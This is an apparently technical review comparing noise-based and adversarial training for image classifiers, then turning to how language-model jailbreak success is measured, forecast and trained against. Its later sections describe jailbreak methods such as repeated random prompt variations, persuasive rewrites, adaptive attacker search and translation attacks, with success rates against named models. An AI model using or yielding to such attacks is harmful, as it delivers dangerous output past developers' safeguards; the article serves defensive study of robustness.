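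Zhang and colleagues are right that the calculation includes misclassified images, but so does the paper's definition, so this is a choice of measure, not a bug. Zaitang Li, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho argue, in a paper that Zhang and colleagues quote in support, that a misclassified sample should have a robustness of zero. A sample with a score of zero stays in the average and lowers it, as in the original measure, whereas *PRBench* drops the sample. The benchmark's adversarial accuracy does count every test image, so the AutoAttack and ProbAcc columns in the first table have different denominators.

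Someone choosing a network to deploy should normally count every image, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not noise caused it. The narrower denominator suits a user who already knows that the clean answers are right, such as an engineer who has checked a camera's output on a few fixed scenes and wants to know how often noise will make it wrong. It also suits a researcher studying stability separately from accuracy, but the fairest comparison would then use only images that all the networks label correctly.

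The benchmark's noise-trained network also weakens the case for the original method over plain noise augmentation. With just one random draw per image, it reaches about 89.4% over all images, slightly above the 88.55% that Robey and colleagues reported for their own method. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher. The benchmark's CVaR network reaches only 83.2%. These results add to the suspicion that tuning ρ had turned the original model into a noise-trained network. The evidence is indirect, because the benchmark lists 20 draws per image for CVaR but no value of ρ.

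### How strong the noise is

Even when all images are counted, PGD training does better than uniform-noise training at the larger radii. In the recalculated table, noise training leads by ten points at the training radius and by less than four at 0.08, but PGD is ahead at 0.10 and leads by 79.5% to 66.4% at 0.12.

The geometry of high dimensions explains why adversarial training protects so well against strong noise. Suppose a flat decision boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the image a distance of 1.74 towards the boundary. Uniform noise of up to 0.12 per value, nearly four times the attacker's limit, moves it towards or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of only about 0.07. An image that withstands the attack is therefore at least 25 standard deviations of the noise away from the boundary.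 Even with a tenth of that margin, noise would push the image across the boundary on only about 0.6% of draws.

Adversarial training therefore pushes a network toward margins far larger than random noise requires, even when it falls well short of worst-case robustness. Training on noise creates little pressure for margins larger than the network needs to handle that noise.

But testing at 0.12 after training at 0.03 mainly shows what happens when a defender badly underestimates the noise. A defender who expects strong noise can train on it. Replacing the uniform training noise with Gaussian noise, which was probably somewhat stronger, closes the gap. By the same calculation from Zhang and colleagues' figures, the Gaussian-trained ResNet-18 handles 79.6% of all images at 0.12, level with PGD. When Wang, Webb and Rainforth trained and tested at about 25/255, noise training beat PGD training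 at 8/255 by nearly four points.

The architecture matters as well. The benchmark includes five vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and which had already learned from other images before their CIFAR-10 training. Multiplying probabilistic robustness at 0.12 by clean accuracy gives these shares of all images, in per cent:

| Network | Ordinary | Uniform noise | PGD |
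|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 70.2 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| DeiT-Small | 81.4 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| ViT-Small | 81.7 | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| ViT-Base | 80.3 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| ViT-Large | 86.7 | 89.1 | 85.6 |

At the strongest noise in the benchmark, uniform-noise training beats PGD on four of the five networks, and on two of them even ordinary training beats PGD. The pre-trained networks already resist noise fairly well, and their clean accuracy is 10 to 18 points lower after PGD training than after noise training. At the training radius, noise training beats PGD by 9 to 15 points on ProbAcc(0.01) over all images.

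So the ResNet-18 results are a poor guide to larger pre-trained networks. PGD training is still clearly the better choice if attackers are a concern, because all five noise-trained transformers have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38% to 43% for the PGD-trained ones.

### Which methods generalise better?

Zhang and colleagues measure generalisation by subtracting each network's score on test images from its score on training images. ResNet-18's gap in probabilistic robustness at the training radius is 3.9 points when trained with CVaR, 4.8 with uniform noise and 11.4 with PGD.

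These gaps can't have the same denominator as the scores in the first table. The PGD-trained network scores 99.63% on test images, so a gap of 11.4 points would put its score on training images above 111%. The figures make sense if the gap calculation includes images the network misclassifies even without noise. The PGD-trained network would then score about 95% on all training images and 83.5% on all test images. Since noise at this radius rarely changes its answers, nearly all of that difference must be a gap in clean accuracy. The finding that noise training generalises better is probably correct, but it is weak evidence about resistance to noise in particular.

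Adversarial training overfits much more under attack. With a 20-step PGD search, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 gets about 74% of training images right but only 49% of test images. For ViT-Large the figures are 97% and 45%. The noise-trained ResNet-18's training and test accuracy differ by 0.04 points under this attack, but only because both are almost zero.

That near-zero gap still raises a network's overall score in the benchmark. The score combines clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy, two measures of probabilistic robustness, two generalisation gaps and training time. Adversarial methods score highest when Zhang and colleagues weight these equally, though they note that a safety-critical system and a consumer product would need different weights.

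They also offer a theoretical reason for the gaps. During training, each step follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters θ. If a small change in θ can alter that gradient sharply, replacing a single training image may lead to quite a different network, which makes overfitting harder to rule out. The theory describes this with two constants, β and η:

change in gradient ≤ β × (change in θ) + η

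η is zero for a plain average over smooth losses, but it can be above zero for a maximum, because a tiny change in θ can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient then jumps. In the bound that Zhang and colleagues use for adversarial training, η grows with the radius of the perturbation set. It adds to the possible generalisation gap a term that more training images do not remove.

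Zhang and colleagues state that CVaR is as well behaved as the average, with η equal to zero, but this is not true in general. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and loss (θ + δ)², where δ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average loss is θ² + 1, which is smooth. CVaR at ρ = 1/2 is the larger of the two losses, (1 + |θ|)², and its slope jumps from −2 to 2 as θ passes zero. CVaR approaches the maximum as ρ shrinks, so it would be surprising if it had none of the maximum's problems at any ρ. The argument therefore helps explain why noise training has a smaller gap, but the CVaR network's small gap needs another explanation.

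### What the training costs

Robey and colleagues claim that their method, CVaR, takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. In *PRBench* it takes twice as long as adversarial training with PGD, at 61 seconds per epoch against 30. Over the benchmark's 100 epochs, that comes to about an hour and 40 minutes for CVaR and 50 minutes for PGD. Uniform-noise training takes five minutes.

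The timings are close to those estimated by counting passes. One forward and backward pass over all the training images takes about 3 seconds. PGD needs ten passes for its search and one for the training step, or about 33 seconds. CVaR with 20 draws per image needs 20 passes, or about 60 seconds. By this estimate, CVaR is faster than PGD only with ten draws or fewer.

The count also leaves almost no time for the ten or so inner steps that adjust the CVaR threshold in the original algorithm. The benchmark probably used far fewer steps, unless its graphics cards processed the extra copies unusually efficiently, so the full algorithm could be even slower.

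Noise training is also faster on the transformers, where PGD takes 8 to 13 times as long. One epoch of ViT-Large takes 82 seconds with uniform noise and 950 with PGD.

### Training on the widest region of errors

Adversarial training may be a good starting point for average-case robustness and still aim at the wrong perturbation. The highest peak of the loss could be a narrow spike that noise will almost never hit, while a lower but wider peak causes most of the failures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, change the inner search accordingly. For each training image, their method, AT-PR, does the following:

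1. Run PGD several times from different random starts and collect the adversarial examples it finds.
2. Around each one, search for the decision boundary to estimate the radius k of the largest surrounding region in which the network gets every point wrong.
3. Train on the adversarial example with the largest k.

The result is still a minimum over networks of a maximum over perturbations, but the maximum is now over width instead of loss.

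The width of a ball of errors is only an indirect guide to the probability of failure. In high dimensions, a ball's volume shrinks so fast as its radius decreases that even a wide ball of errors may fill a negligible fraction of the perturbation set. The probability of failure under random noise depends on how far the whole region of errors extends, and a wide ball may indicate that the region extends far.

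For a linear classifier, AT-PR and a perfect PGD search would train on the same perturbation, because the adversarial example with the widest surrounding region of errors is the one furthest past the boundary, which also has the highest loss. The two methods can differ only where the boundary curves, which may be why their results are so similar.

The search can also miss the widest region. If 5% of random starts lead to a particular peak, five PGD runs have a 77% chance of missing it. More starts probably lead to wide regions than to narrow ones, so the chance of missing the widest may be lower.

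Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 38 networks and report that AT-PR improves probabilistic robustness more than worst-case adversarial training, with a smaller loss in generalisation. The later benchmark, from an overlapping group of researchers, shows much smaller differences. On the ResNet-18, AT-PR's probabilistic robustness is 0.05 points higher than PGD's at the training radius and 0.6 points higher at a radius of 0.12. Its generalisation gap for probabilistic robustness is slightly larger, at 11.7 points against 11.4. Its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.3 points lower.

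AT-PR also takes 160 seconds per epoch, over five times as long as PGD. It spends most of that time finding candidates, since five runs of ten steps should take about 150 seconds by the earlier count. KL-PGD takes 27 seconds and has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than AT-PR. Over all images, it also beats AT-PR at every radius, by about a point or less. Zhang and colleagues built KL-PGD as a diagnostic tool, but it looks like the better choice on this network.

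KL-PGD's advantage may come from how its search treats images that the network already gets wrong. An ordinary PGD search pushes these images even further from the right answer. KL-PGD's search only tries to change the network's output, so it may push some of these images towards the right answer, and the hardest images would then interfere less with learning the rest. The published results don't test this explanation, and the advantage doesn't hold everywhere. On ViT-Large, KL-PGD has lower clean accuracy than PGD.

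A newer comparison also casts doubt on AT-PR's advantage in clean accuracy. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir retrained AT-PR and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two architectures each, and AT-PR had lower clean accuracy than PGD in all four cases. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the product of clean accuracy and probabilistic robustness at a noise scale of 0.1 was 78.1% for PGD and 76.5% for AT-PR.

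## What does averaging over attacks mean for language models?

A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. For an image, the perturbation set Δ can be a box of small pixel changes around the original. Text has no natural equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and a paraphrase can keep the meaning without reusing any of the words. An attack doesn't have to preserve the original request either. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model should avoid harmful output whichever prompt triggers it.

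In practice, a collection of attack prompts, or a program that generates them, takes the place of the prior μ. Testers apply it to a list of harmful requests and report the mean attack success rate:

mean attack success rate = average over requests of the probability that a judge marks the reply as harmful, for a prompt drawn from the attack collection and a reply drawn from the model

This is an average-case 0-1 loss, but it has more sources of randomness than the loss for images. The judge is usually another language model, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the attacker, the target model and the judge as three sources of randomness. Even a fixed prompt therefore succeeds only with some probability. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), prompts that had worked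 once worked again only about 20% of the time.

### How the mix of attacks changes the ranking

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three models from the AI company Anthropic on 7,826 harmful requests. One attack was an adaptive search, in which an attacking model rewrote its prompts in response to the target's replies. Another rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, with no feedback. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models called the reply harmful. These are success rates among the attempts that each model answered, in per cent, with a calculated row for an equal mix:

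| Attack mix | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search only | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Half search, half persuasion | 6.6 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| Persuasion only | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

The highest rate is 1.2 times the lowest under search, 2 times under the equal mix and 14 times under persuasion. A tester who reported only one of these rows could call the models nearly equal or very different, depending on which row they chose.

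The denominator matters here as much as it did in *PRBench*. Fable 5 gave an empty reply to 44% of attempts, and the table leaves those out, so each model's figures cover a different set of prompts. Over all attempts, search succeeded 8.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's rate is no longer similar to the other two. An empty reply does no harm, so the rate over all attempts better measures how much harmful output an attacker gets. The rate among answered attempts is more useful for studying how the model behaves when it replies.

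Pooling attempts can also weight the attack families by accident. Franco ran six kinds of fixed obfuscation against Opus 4.8. These made up 70% of all attempts on that model but succeeded only 0.17% of the time, which pulled the pooled success rate down to 2.0%, less than a quarter of the rate under search. Group DRO avoids this dilution by averaging within each attack family and taking the highest average.

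The average success rate also depends on the mix of requests. With search and persuasion attacks pooled, attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Attacks on criminal and economic requests succeeded 8.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 13.5% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacking model in a later round of tests, so a stronger attacker could explain some of its apparent weakness.

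Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of attacks, even when the attacks and requests stay the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that translated the request ranked first, with 96.0% success, when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

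### Why success grows slowly with repeated tries

Hughes and colleagues attacked models with random variations of 159 harmful requests, trying up to 10,000 variations of each. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attack broke 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. Across many models, the results roughly followed a power law in the number of tries N:

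−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

This is surprising at first, because if each try on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The slower decline comes from averaging over requests with different values of p:

share of requests unbroken after N tries = average over requests of (1 − p)^N

Suppose each attack attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and p is 50% for every request. After ten tries, only 0.1% of requests remain unbroken. If p is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean success rate on one try is still 50%, but the share of requests unbroken after N tries is 1/(N + 1), or 9% after ten. The same mean success rate on one try can therefore lead to very different risks under repeated tries.

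Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the power law to requests with a very small success probability per try, p. After N tries, most requests with p well above 1/N have been broken, and most with p well below 1/N have not. If the share of requests with p below s is proportional to s^α for small s, the unbroken share falls roughly like N^(−α).

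Feng and colleagues turn this into a forecast by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. For large N,

unbroken share ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that the researchers use in a simulation, the mean success rate on one try is 9%. About 26% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. If every request had a 9% success rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would survive the first 100 tries. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means risk grows quickly with more tries, but their formula implies the opposite.

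They fitted the model to 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate as its true p. The simpler method treats a request as unbreakable if all 100 tries failed, so it tends to underestimate the risk.

Rankings can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often on one try than prompts from a trained attack generator, but they overtook them by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the generator's prompts on 75%. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead reports how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% risk. By that measure, the open model Tulu 3 was hardest to break after its supervised training and became easier to break in two later stages.

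The power law may be only an approximation. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), the exponent for one model rises from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli proposes that p is approximately log-normal across requests, which makes extremely small values rarer than a Beta distribution does. Both distributions were fitted to at most 100 variations per request and extrapolated to 10,000. On two open models, the log-normal predictions of the share of requests left unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta predictions were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

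The same work offers an explanation for reports that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. A benchmark has a finite list of requests, and once an attack has broken nearly all of them, the curve depends on the hardest one left. That request has a single p, so its chance of survival falls exponentially. These experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added noise to the models' internal representation of the text, so the results may not hold for the largest models. In a human audit, only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, although the log-normal model still predicted well with a stricter judge.

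### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

The share of unbroken requests depends on the requests that are hardest to break. A developer about to release a model needs to know about the few prompts most likely to cause harm, which are at the other end of the distribution. Tests typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model may receive billions a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each prompt the probability that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. They then ask how high this probability will be for the worst of n prompts. Their forecast is the level that a fraction 1/n of prompts exceeds, which is the ρ-quantile at ρ = 1/n with this probability as the loss. A test with 1,000 prompts can't measure the quantile for 100,000 directly, so they extrapolate:

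1. Convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples, explains why the top of many distributions should follow such a line. On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two-thirds. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

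In the main experiments, a language model generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst results. They tested two 2024 Claude models and the versions of those models before safety training. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

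The average error over all settings was larger, at 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. A baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, instead of just the top ten, was off by 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

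Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full replies and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across a deployment, which can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce one. All the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who changes tactics after seeing the model's replies breaks that assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for the model might break it too.

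### What worst-case bounds can cover

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to bound worst-case robustness from above and below. For the upper bound, they ran a strong search for attacks with full access to the defended model. In tests on three models and 50 harmful requests, four defences without randomness kept at most 2% robustness and usually none. Defences that randomly alter the input appeared to keep 62% to 88%, but the researchers think that the randomness mainly hampers the search and that many successful attacks remain undiscovered.

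For the lower bound, they apply randomised smoothing to a safety detector, a classifier that flags harmful requests. They randomly replace or mask tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads, and average the detector's answers. As with images, the certificate assumes the worst detector consistent with the measured detection rate. Finding this detector is a knapsack problem. The solution is a detector that flags the noisy texts whose probability the attack reduces most, adding texts in that order until their total probability matches the detection rate.

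For a detector based on GPT-4o, the average certificate covers changes to 2.02 tokens. For one based on Llama 3, it covers changes to 6.41 tokens when the attacker may only change tokens in a region added to the end of the request. A paraphrase can easily change more tokens than either certificate allows. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed detector's decision, not the language model's reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites further evidence from 2025 that attackers who know how a defence works can bypass most existing guardrails.

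### Training on a learned distribution of attacks

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training for language models searches hard around too few prompts. Their method, distributional adversarial training, starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position, to generate many prompts that might lead to it. It then looks for the worst small change to the model's internal representation of each prompt:

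minimise over θ the average, over generated prompts x, of [ max over δ of the loss at x + δ ]

The method averages over prompts but still takes the worst case around each one. For every harmful behaviour, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model before training. The prior therefore favours prompts that the original model handled badly, but it stays fixed during training, whereas a loss-weighted attack distribution changes as the model does.

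They tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. The table gives the percentage of behaviours that each attack broke on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The last column counts a behaviour as broken if any of the five attacks in the full test succeeded:

| Training | Gradient search | Iterative rewriting | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
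| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Worst-case step only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Averaging over generated prompts and searching around each prompt protect against different attacks, and only the combination lowers the overall attack success rate. But the "generated prompts" attack uses the same method that produced the training prompts, so it is not an unseen attack. Among the attacks new to the model, training on generated prompts alone helped considerably against gradient search and iterative rewriting, but little against random variations. Adding generated prompts to the worst-case step lowered the success rate of iterative rewriting from 13% to 8%, but raised that of gradient search from 4% to 8%.

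The results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model are more encouraging. Compared with the worst-case step alone, the combined method lowered attack success from 9% to 5% under gradient search, from 14% to 0% under iterative rewriting and from 11% to 2% under random variations. The share of behaviours broken by at least one attack fell from 93% to 18%.

Both models became less helpful. On XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the Llama model's score fell from 66.0% to 46.4% and the Qwen model's from 74.8% to 46.4%. The worst-case step alone also lowered the Llama score to 46.4%, but it lowered the Qwen score only to 54.4%.

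The quality of the generated prompts mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour gave 39% robustness against the generated-prompt attack, compared with 46% for a single effective prompt and 78% for the 16 most effective. Hu and colleagues also prove that the loss on generated prompts is close to the loss on real ones if the two distributions are close in total variation distance. If the real distribution contains mostly attacks that the generator never produces, that distance is near 1 and the bound gives almost no information about the loss on real prompts.

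### The missing test of tail objectives

There appears to be no published test of the q-norm or CVaR objectives that trains a language model on a distribution of attack prompts. The closest relative of the tilted loss is a method by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, which reweights the model's replies instead of the attacks. A reward model scores each reply, and the training samples bad replies from a distribution proportional to

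(probability of the reply under the current model) × exp(−β × reward)

This is the same exponential weighting as in the tilted loss, with low reward counted as high loss. As training makes bad replies rarer, ordinary sampling produces fewer of them to learn from. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second model to produce bad replies. They lower the probability of those replies in the main model and use ordinary reinforcement learning to maintain its average reward.

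On models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, this gave a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad replies than standard training did. Gradient-search attacks also seemed to succeed less often, though that test used only ten prompts. The researchers used CVaR to evaluate the replies but did not train on it. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to limit the toxicity of a language model's output as data arrive, which is also different from training against a prior over attacks.

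CVaR training might work better on text than it did on images, where 20 random draws contain little information about the failures that PGD finds. Trying up to 100 random variations of each request jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 41% of requests, so a sample of practical size would often contain failures to train on.
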